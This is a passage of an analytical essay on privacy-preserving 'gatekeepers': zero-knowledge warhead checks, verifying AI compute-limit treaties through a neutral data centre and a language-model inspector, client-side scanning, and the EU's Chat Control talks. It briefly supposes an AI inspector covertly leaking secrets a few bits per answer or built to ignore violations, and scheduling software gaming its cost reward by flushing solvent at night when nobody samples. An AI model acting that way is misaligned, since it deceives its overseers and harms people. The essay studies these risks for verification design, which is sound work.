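In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), Philippe, Goldston and colleagues tested this with aluminium and steel cubes under a black hood. They compared a reference pattern ten times with each of five others, one identical and four altered. The system could confirm the identical object and distinguish objects that differed significantly.

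Other groups have tried different ways to hide the warhead's design. Engel and Danagoulian (2019), in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, put a filter of undisclosed composition in the beam, so inspectors could learn at most the combined composition of the warhead and the filter. Sweany, Marleau and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement*, built an imaging system that raises an alarm if two objects differ. In twenty laboratory trials, the alarm rates matched their model's predictions, and the team judged the rates high enough to encourage compliance.

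All these methods need a genuine warhead for comparison. Researchers at the China Institute of Atomic Energy want to use a neural network instead. *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm* (Lyu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which neutrons from the object pass through a plastic block with 400 holes, some of which the host has filled in a secret random pattern. This scrambles the image, and the network is used to determine from the scrambled image whether the object contains enough weapons-grade uranium. The two sides would train the network together on simulated warheads and fakes, and seal it before the inspection.

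The network also accepts loose uranium of the right mass and enrichment. Lyu and colleagues intended this, because it shows that the network doesn't depend on the warhead's design. But a state with spare uranium could present a container of it, get credit for dismantling a warhead, and keep the warhead. All the results come from simulations, and the paper gives no error rate. The Star's *China unveils world’s first AI nuke inspector* (2025) reported that the project had completed only its first step. According to Digital Watch's *China creates AI to detect real nuclear warheads*, the project still needs military approval and acceptance by other states.

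### What an agreement on AI would have to check

Inspectors can examine a warhead with a detector, but to check a finished training run they have to rely on records. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from Oxford University's AI governance initiative, examines how states could check each other's records. An agreement might limit chips, training runs or deployments, and checking each limit requires different evidence.

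| What the agreement limits | Main evidence | What has to stay secret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | Sales records, satellite images, power use, inspectors' counts | Little, unless the site is military |
| Training runs | Code, training data, saved copies of the model, network traffic | Almost all of it |
| Deployments | The running model, users' requests, the model's replies | The model's weights and the exchanges |

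Chips need little confidential computation, because inspectors can count them without learning what they compute. For training and deployment, Harack and colleagues propose a scheme with two data centres:

1. The state under inspection runs its computations in its own data centre. Special hardware there produces cryptographic commitments, which are short fingerprints of the code, data and models.
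2. The rival state receives the fingerprints, which reveal nothing about the contents.
3. Later, the inspected state brings the actual files to a neutral data centre that both states built and guard. Matching fingerprints prove that these are the files it used.
4. The rival brings its tests, which may also be secret.
5. The neutral data centre runs the tests on the files, and only the results leave.

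Keeping the tests secret stops a state from training its model to pass them, and can also protect what they contain. For example, a test of whether a model knows how to make biological weapons may itself contain that knowledge (Harack, 2026, *AI Verification*).

The fingerprints could come from confidential-computing features that some AI chips already have, or from new devices that monitor the network between the chips. Harack and colleagues think states could build and install such devices after as little as several months of focused work, since older factories could make them and both sides could inspect them. New security features on the AI chips themselves would take years, and nobody can check the whole structure of a leading chip without destroying it.

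They rate the prospects for six sample agreements as follows:

| Agreement | Verifiable today | After five years of serious effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
| Share AI chips | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
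| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

These estimates are more cautious than they may look, because Harack and colleagues assume that states can train large models across many small sites, that better algorithms will quickly reduce the computing power needed, and that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work. But the researchers also assume serious effort, and say that AI computations will remain largely unverifiable without political will.

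Parts of the scheme already exist. OpenMined, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute piloted one procedure with a small public model. Cryptographic proofs can also show that an agreed model produced a given reply. Neither method can show what a state does on undeclared chips.

### Where a language model would help

Ordinary software can add up chip-hours and compare fingerprints, but it has more trouble with records that have no fixed format. A data centre's log may list a job as "eval sweep 7, resumed", and somebody has to read the code to find out whether the job tested a model or trained one. Engineers' messages may explain why a cluster was busy for a week with no job in the log. Purchase orders may show that a ministry bought chips through a company that sells farm equipment. An expert could interpret these records, but would also learn a lot about the other state's AI programme.

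Harack writes that designers can make code that, unlike a human inspector, retains and transmits only what the job needs, and that both states can check every byte of it. At the mock weapons laboratory in Norway, Torland could read the inspectors' notes but couldn't make them forget what they had seen.

Two states could agree to use a language model as an inspector and erase it afterwards. They would load it onto a computer in the neutral data centre, let it read the records, release its one-word verdict, and then wipe or shred everything that held the records. But nobody can check a model's weights line by line to prove that they do only what the job requires, so in that respect the model is more like a human inspector than like code.

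Erasure also destroys evidence of how the model reached its verdict. The British-Norwegian box had the same problem, because inspectors couldn't examine the module that had processed the data. If someone disputes the verdict, the inspected state can bring back the same files for a different model to read, and the fingerprints will show whether anyone has changed them.

### A limit on computing power

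Suppose Torland and Luvania both have AI industries now and have agreed not to train any model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Torland declares a data centre with 20,000 AI chips. If each chip averages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the centre performs about 6.9 × 10²³ operations per day and would take about 145 days to reach the limit.

Luvania's inspectors have counted the chips, and they read the electricity meter every month. Devices on the network send Luvania fingerprints of the data that passes between the chips, including the saved copies of each model. Torland keeps the job log, the code and the models until the check. The treaty permits one question about each half-year: did any model trained here use more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the training of any earlier model it was built from? The gatekeeper may answer "no", "yes" or "unclear".

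Torland's log lists two runs, one of 60 days and one of 90. They used about 4.1 × 10²⁵ and 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations, so each is well under the limit, but their total of 1.04 × 10²⁶ is over it. Whether Torland broke the treaty depends on whether the second model was built from the first.

If the second run started from an exact copy of the first model, the fingerprints match, and Luvania can see this without any gatekeeper. If Torland's engineers changed the copy slightly, the fingerprints differ, but a fixed program in the neutral data centre could compare the two models and find them almost identical. Torland could also have started the second model from scratch and trained it on millions of the first model's answers, in which case the two sets of weights might have little in common. A language model that read the code could find the script that collected the answers. It would still have to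 decide whether training on them counts as building one model from another, and it should answer "unclear" if the treaty doesn't cover this case.

Even if the answer is "no", Luvania will still worry about undeclared data centres. About 8,000 chips of the same kind could reach the limit in a year. If each uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, together they need about 11 megawatts, as much as an ordinary factory might use. Satellites would easily spot a huge new data centre but might miss one this small. Luvania would need to know how many chips Torland has bought or made, and where they all went.

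Torland worries because its code and models had to enter the neutral data centre. If Luvania has found a way into the machines there, it can steal in an afternoon what Torland took 150 days to train.

### Rival chips and rival models

Neither state has much reason to accept a gatekeeper that runs on the other's chips. Harack considers today's confidential computing good enough for commercial models, but thinks relying on it might be foolhardy if the United States or China tried hard to break it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests a solution might take years of joint work.

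Arms-control engineers have some experience with such joint work. Britain and Norway designed their box together because it shows only a simple coloured light, which neither side would have reason to believe if it had not helped design the box. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* proposes supplying a barrier's hardware separately from the software built into it. A neutral data centre could also use slower chips from an older factory that both states had watched, since it only has to check training runs, not repeat them in full. The data centre might then have to use a smaller language model, which would miss more.

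Instead of agreeing on one language model, each state could supply its own. Both models would read the records, and either could trigger further checks. Luvania's model could then report a violation that Torland's had missed by accident or been designed to ignore. But Torland would be letting a model trained by its rival read its secrets.

Allowing only three possible answers reduces this risk less than one might expect, because each answer can still carry up to 1.6 bits. The Earth's surface covers about 5 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so identifying any one of them takes 49 bits. If Torland's army had used the data centre and the records included the position of a missile launcher, a model secretly leaking data could reveal the launcher's position to within a square metre in 31 answers. The treaty therefore has to allow few questions, and Torland should keep military work away from the declared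 data centres. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI facilities apart from other sensitive equipment for a similar reason. They also suggest checking activity some time after it happens. By then a launcher may have moved and a training method may be out of date, but a warhead design would still be worth stealing.

### What to do about a "yes"

If the gatekeeper answers "yes" and Luvania's government wants to impose sanctions, or leave the treaty and start a large training run of its own, it will have to persuade its allies and its parliament. It can't show them the records, and Torland will say that the model made a mistake, which may be true. If the gatekeeper checked 100 data centres monthly and 2% of the checks produced a false alarm, there would be 24 false alarms a year.

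An alarm could instead lead to an inspection by people. *Article X*, part of a draft AI treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website, proposes rules for such inspections. The website accompanies a book by two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Under the draft, a member state could ask an international agency for a challenge inspection of a suspected site. If a majority of the agency's executive council approved, the host would have to grant access within 24 hours, and officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. Both the accuser and the accused would have to approve the inspectors, who could pass on only information relevant to the treaty.

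Torland could delete its logs within those 24 hours, but it would struggle to move 8,000 chips past the officials and couldn't change the fingerprints Luvania already held. The draft allows at most 20 such inspections a year in any one country, so 24 false alarms would exceed that limit. Many alarms would therefore need a less intrusive response, such as having a second model read the same files or having Torland release the one document that explains them.

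Harack and colleagues recommend using several methods in parallel, because each has its own weaknesses, and the RAND Corporation's *Verifying International Agreements on AI* takes the same approach. Two independent methods would miss fewer violations than one. But if both had to read Torland's secrets and each had a 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of a leak would rise to about 2%. Satellites, electricity meters and chip counts are especially useful additions because they make cheating harder without giving another machine access to the code and models.

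Whistleblowers could reveal a hidden data centre that nobody thought to photograph. *Article X* would ban retaliation against them and require member states to offer them and their families asylum.

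## Who sets the disclosure policy, and who gains from it

Even if a gatekeeper never leaked, never lied and always followed its policy, people would still disagree about what the policy should permit, who may change it and whom the gatekeeper should watch. At a chemical plant, that disagreement is mostly between the company and a regulator. It affects far more people when the gatekeeper checks everyone's messages and photos and discloses what it finds to the police.

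### The case for optimism

Ben Garfinkel's talk *The Case for Privacy Optimism* (2020) distinguishes social privacy, which people lose when family, neighbours or colleagues learn things about them, from institutional privacy, which they lose when governments and companies do. Garfinkel argues that technology has mostly improved social privacy. A teenager can now read about birth control without asking anyone in the village. But institutional privacy has declined, partly because information is "lumpy", Garfinkel's word for the bundling problem. A phone company has to know whom its customers call, and from that it could work out who is having an affair or receiving chemotherapy.

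Garfinkel hopes that software can separate the information a check needs from the private information that comes with it. The first full-body scanners at airports showed staff a detailed image of each passenger's naked body. After people objected, new software turned the scans into cartoonish figures that still showed whether someone was carrying a weapon.

In another example, a thief has robbed banks in several towns. The FBI could collect the call logs from each town and look for phones that were present at every robbery. With three logs of 10,000 phones each, it would hold records on nearly 30,000 people. Using secure multi-party computation, it could instead learn only the phone numbers, perhaps four, that appear in all three logs.

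Gooen extends this to people in power. A gatekeeper could watch police officers and officials for bribery and reveal something only when it found signs of a crime. It could show that a surveillance agency had used little data and kept to its rules, or check a government's claim that it must keep a secret for national security. Gooen expects such systems to make institutions more trustworthy and reduce data abuse.

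Garfinkel and Gooen are both cautious about the near future. Garfinkel thinks AI has almost certainly harmed institutional privacy so far and will probably continue to for a while. Gooen expects much more monitoring once it is cheap.

### A phone that reports only matches

Client-side scanning is the closest thing to this idea that a company has proposed for the general public. Software on a phone examines private content and reports only what matches a list. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Bugs in our Pockets*, describe how it would work for images of child sexual abuse:

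1. An organisation that is legally allowed to hold such images computes a fingerprint of each one. These fingerprints, unlike the ones used in attestation, barely change if somebody resizes the image.
2. The phone's maker puts the list of fingerprints into a software update.
3. The phone compares its owner's images with the list.
4. If it finds a match, a server probably checks the image again, and a person may then look at it.
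5. The company may report a confirmed match to the police.

Apple announced the first concrete design in August 2021. It would scan only for known illegal images and use elaborate cryptography to keep everything else private. Users could avoid the scan by not backing up photos to iCloud, Apple's storage service. Apple had abandoned the plan by December 2022, according to a list of earlier posts in Tsai (2025), *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*.

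This system is good by the optimists' measure, because the police learn nothing about people who have no illegal images. *Bugs in our Pockets*, a paper by Abelson and 13 other security researchers, nevertheless calls it bulk interception, automated and spread across everyone's devices. Its main objection is that the list of image fingerprints can change. A fingerprint doesn't show whether the original image depicts abuse or a protest, so the phone's owner can't tell which images are on the list. Someone could search for protesters just by adding fingerprints. Extending the search from images to text or speech would take one software update. Abelson and colleagues expect pressure to expand both the list and the type of search, from courts dealing with revenge porn, from copyright owners, and from organisations that search for missing children and would like the phones to recognise faces.

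A language model would be even easier to redirect than an image scanner, which needs examples of each new kind of image it looks for. If a gatekeeper reads messages for plans to dump solvent, adding one sentence to its prompt is enough to make it look for plans to go on strike.

Supporters can reply that possible misuse is a poor reason to give up a system's present benefits. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that compiles lists of abuse images, wrote in November 2025 that matching known images works, is already in use and preserves privacy (reported in anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control*, 2026). The European Union's negotiations provide some evidence about whether the list would grow.

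### Where the EU's scanning law stands

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law against child sexual abuse, widely known as Chat Control, that would have included scanning encrypted messages. In November 2025 the member states' governments dropped the explicit obligation to scan. A temporary law in force since July 2026 lets companies scan messages voluntarily until 3 April 2028. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) notes that end-to-end encrypted services, such as WhatsApp and Signal, are exempt. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo currently scan messages.

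The two sides in the talks on a permanent law disagree about what companies may search for and in whose messages. According to a German diplomatic cable from 18 November, at least nine governments want companies to be free to search for known images, for images not yet on any list, and for grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them. Detecting grooming requires interpreting conversations. The European Parliament wants searches only for known material, only in the accounts of specific people, and only with prior approval, which press reports say would come from a judge.

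A sixth round of talks ended in late September without agreement on private chats (Rudl, *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*, 2026). By late November the governments were apparently considering bypassing the Parliament's negotiators (Rudl, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, 2026).

The negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out. But Ireland, which chairs the governments' side, has proposed removing the explicit protection for encryption from the voluntary scheme, according to Reuter (2026) in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*. The proposal leaked on 1 December, and the German Bar Association warns that the change could allow client-side scanning. Nearly 600 scientists have signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning, which Breyer (2026) publicised in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning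 mandate*. The Internet Watch Foundation has told the Irish government that children's safety is at risk without a quick agreement, according to O’Keeffe (2026) in *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*.

The negotiators hope to finish on 8 December. If they fail, the temporary law stays in force until April 2028.

This history gives both sides some support. Governments did ask for more than known images, and a protection that looked settled in November was back in dispute by December. But the dispute is about a public law, and opponents have so far stopped the compulsory scanning that the Commission first proposed. *Bugs in our Pockets* treats unannounced changes as the greater danger.

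### Who can change the policy, and who hears about it

French and Dutch police once took control of the update server for Encrochat, a messaging app that drug dealers used, and installed an altered version that made messages easy to intercept. The same method would work on a gatekeeper, and neither its owner nor the people in its records would notice.

The people in the records usually have no say in a policy change, even one made openly. At the chemical plant, the company and the environmental agency might agree to let inspectors ask about individual workers' mistakes, since both have reasons to want this. The workers named on the shift lists would have no part in that agreement.

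One way to represent them is to give the records to an intermediary with a legal duty to act in their interest, as a lawyer has towards a client. Jennifer King, who co-authored a World Economic Forum report on the idea, argues for it in Stanford HAI's *Advancing the Case for Data Intermediaries* (2022). The intermediary could negotiate terms on people's behalf, partly through a software agent. King would even require large companies to turn over their stores of personal data to such intermediaries.

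An intermediary that owes its loyalty to everyone in the records would suit medical or genetic data, where those people mostly want the same things. It works less well where the purpose is to catch someone. If it owed loyalty to both the workers and the managers of a plant, it would have to decide whether to protect a manager who ignored a leak, and it would also have to obey a court.

### Can a court make the gatekeeper disclose more?

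If the company keeps its own copy of the emails, a court can order the company to hand them over, and the gatekeeper makes no difference. The case is harder if the gatekeeper holds the only readable copy inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). Its operator could truthfully tell the court that it can't read the emails, but the court might order the operator to install software that can.

Abelson and colleagues write that the EU, Britain and Australia already have laws that let them require technology companies to redirect existing scanning systems. India requires large messaging services to be able to identify who first sent a message. According to anoni.net, an order to identify the sender can come from a court or another competent authority, applies only to serious offences, and doesn't extend to the message's content. China's counter-terrorism law goes further and requires internet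 companies to provide technical access and help with decryption.

How much a court could demand would depend on the gatekeeper's design. A language model's flexibility makes it useful to inspectors, but also to anyone with a court order. The operator of a fixed program could object that writing a new one was too great a burden. That objection would sound weak if the gatekeeper were a language model that had already read the emails, because the operator could comply by giving it a one-sentence instruction.

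A gatekeeper that no court could open would be worse in some cases, because a company could deposit its most incriminating emails, destroy its own copies, and rely on the policy to block questions about them. So the law needs some way to override a policy, and the argument is over how narrow that override should be. The German Bar Association's conditions for searching private messages are a reasonable model. It wants to require concrete suspicion, a judge's order and named suspects, limit searches to known abuse material, and protect communication with lawyers.

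Even a narrow order can reach whatever the gatekeeper holds, so only records that nobody collected or that the system has already deleted are entirely safe from it.

### Does cheaper monitoring mean more of it?

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, relied on hundreds of thousands of employees and informants. Garfinkel asks what would happen if a state could do the same work for a hundredth of the cost.

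Suppose that analysts watch 1,000 people and learn 100 private facts about each that are unrelated to any crime. A gatekeeper would reveal only one such fact per person, usually through a false alarm. But if watching each person also cost a hundredth as much, the state could watch 100,000 people on the same budget and would still learn 100,000 irrelevant facts.

If only disclosures matter, the gatekeeper makes things neither better nor worse. But some people think being watched is itself a loss. *Maciej Cegłowski on Privacy in the Information Age* (Schneier, 2019) quotes Cegłowski's essay on "ambient privacy", the idea that everyday life should stay outside the reach of monitoring and mostly go unrecorded. On this view, the gatekeeper has made things a hundred times worse, however little it discloses. Optimists compare it with today's bulk collection, while critics compare it with leaving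 people alone. Which comparison is right depends on whether the gatekeeper replaces existing surveillance or reaches people whom nobody watched before. Client-side scanning would reach new people, since it could search files that never leave the phone.

When proof is easy to give, privacy can also become harder to keep, even if no one is forced to give it up. Gooen suggests that a gatekeeper could confirm a suspect's alibi without saying where they were, and points out that if everyone but the murderer proves their innocence, the murderer stands out. Anyone who refuses on principle stands out too. If there are 100 equally likely suspects, and the murderer and four innocent people decline to ask their gatekeepers, the chance that any one of those four is guilty appears to rise from 1% to 20%, which will make it hard for them to keep declining.

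Cost used to limit how many people a state could watch. Where that limit disappears, a legal limit has to replace it, and the Parliament's demand for named suspects and prior approval would provide one.

### Can rulers exempt themselves?

Gooen hopes that democracies will use gatekeepers to hold officials to account. Power in a democracy is divided, and a corrupt senator hurts their own party, so the party has a reason to insist on monitoring its members. But the party may not want voters to find out about the corruption, and it would prefer a gatekeeper that reports only to the party's leaders.

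Gooen expects authoritarian rulers to install gatekeepers that strengthen their control and ban any that might expose them. Someone who faces no pressure to prove their honesty can refuse to use a gatekeeper. The same technology could therefore make democratic governments more accountable and dictatorships more stable.

Exemptions appear in democracies too. Alexandersson (2026), a Swedish blogger, points out in *Chat Control* that the EU's proposal exempts communication systems that aren't open to the public, including those of government agencies. Politicians are therefore exempt when they do official business on such a system, but not when they use WhatsApp. The governments say this is partly to protect confidential information. Alexandersson asks why confidentiality matters less when ordinary people write to each other.

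There are good reasons to exempt a defence ministry's messages from scanning, but an official who can choose between a monitored channel and an exempt one can use the exempt one to discuss a bribe.

Gooen worries that a firm could also leave a decision to an automated process that it is confident will break the law, for example by colluding with competitors, instead of hiding an illegal decision in a private conversation. The firm could then deny that it intended any wrongdoing.

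At the chemical plant, the managers might replace their weekly meeting with scheduling software and reward the software only for cutting waste disposal costs. It might learn to flush the pipes at night, when nobody takes samples. If the inspector asked whether any manager had ordered a discharge or knew of one, the gatekeeper could search every email and truthfully answer "no".

The inspector could do better by asking what happened to the solvent, what the managers told the software to achieve, and whether anyone checked the results. The law would also have to hold the company responsible for what its software does, or a truthful gatekeeper would mainly help the company prove that nobody was to blame.

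### What the proposed remedies would fix

**Publishing the policy and fixing it by attestation** would protect against secret changes. If an operator altered the policy, its fingerprint would change and the owner's device would stop sending records. This protection works better for a policy in ordinary language than for a list of images. Nobody can lawfully publish the images, so the public would see that the list had 500 new entries but not what they showed. Readers can at least understand "report only discharges over 50 kilograms", though the model would have to interpret much of a vaguer rule. Attestation would not stop a government from openly adopting a bad policy.

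**Requiring several parties to approve each change** would stop any one of them from acting alone. *Bugs in our Pockets* lists this among the standard principles of secure design. The requirement also makes useful changes harder. Suppose five bodies vote independently, each with a 20% chance of approving a harmful change and a 90% chance of approving a necessary one.

| Approvals needed | Harmful change passes | Necessary change passes |
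| --- | --- | --- |
| One of one | 20% | 90% |
| Three of five | 6% | 99% |
| Five of five | 0.03% | 59% |

The figures that make three out of five look like a sensible rule assume that the bodies are independent. If the bodies are all in one country, its government may be able to order them all to agree. Bodies in different countries would be harder to coerce. The rule also protects only groups that have a vote, so the plant's workers would need one.

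**Public counts of disclosures** would show whether monitoring was growing. From February 2027, companies that scan messages under the EU's temporary law must publish their number of matches and their error rates, including false positives, according to *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026). Counts of reports are of little use without data on outcomes. Facebook reported more than 20 million suspected cases of child abuse material in the United States in 2020, but Abelson and colleagues found no proper statistics on how many such reports led to investigations, prosecutions and convictions, which they want to know. A government could also publish how many officials its gatekeepers cover, which would reveal any exemption for officials. But the operator produces the counts, so somebody has to compare them with a disclosure log. And a count can't show whether a rise comes from more crime or from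 a broader policy.

**Expiry dates** would stop a policy from continuing by default. The EU's temporary law on voluntary scanning shows how they work. In March 2026 the Parliament rejected the automated assessment of previously unknown material by a single vote. By July the EU had adopted the current temporary law, and the Commission and the governments now want to make voluntary scanning permanent. The deadlines gave opponents a real chance to win, but supporters needed to succeed only once before each deadline. The next deadline is 3 April 2028, and the Commission's evaluation is due that February, which leaves legislators about two months to read it before they vote.
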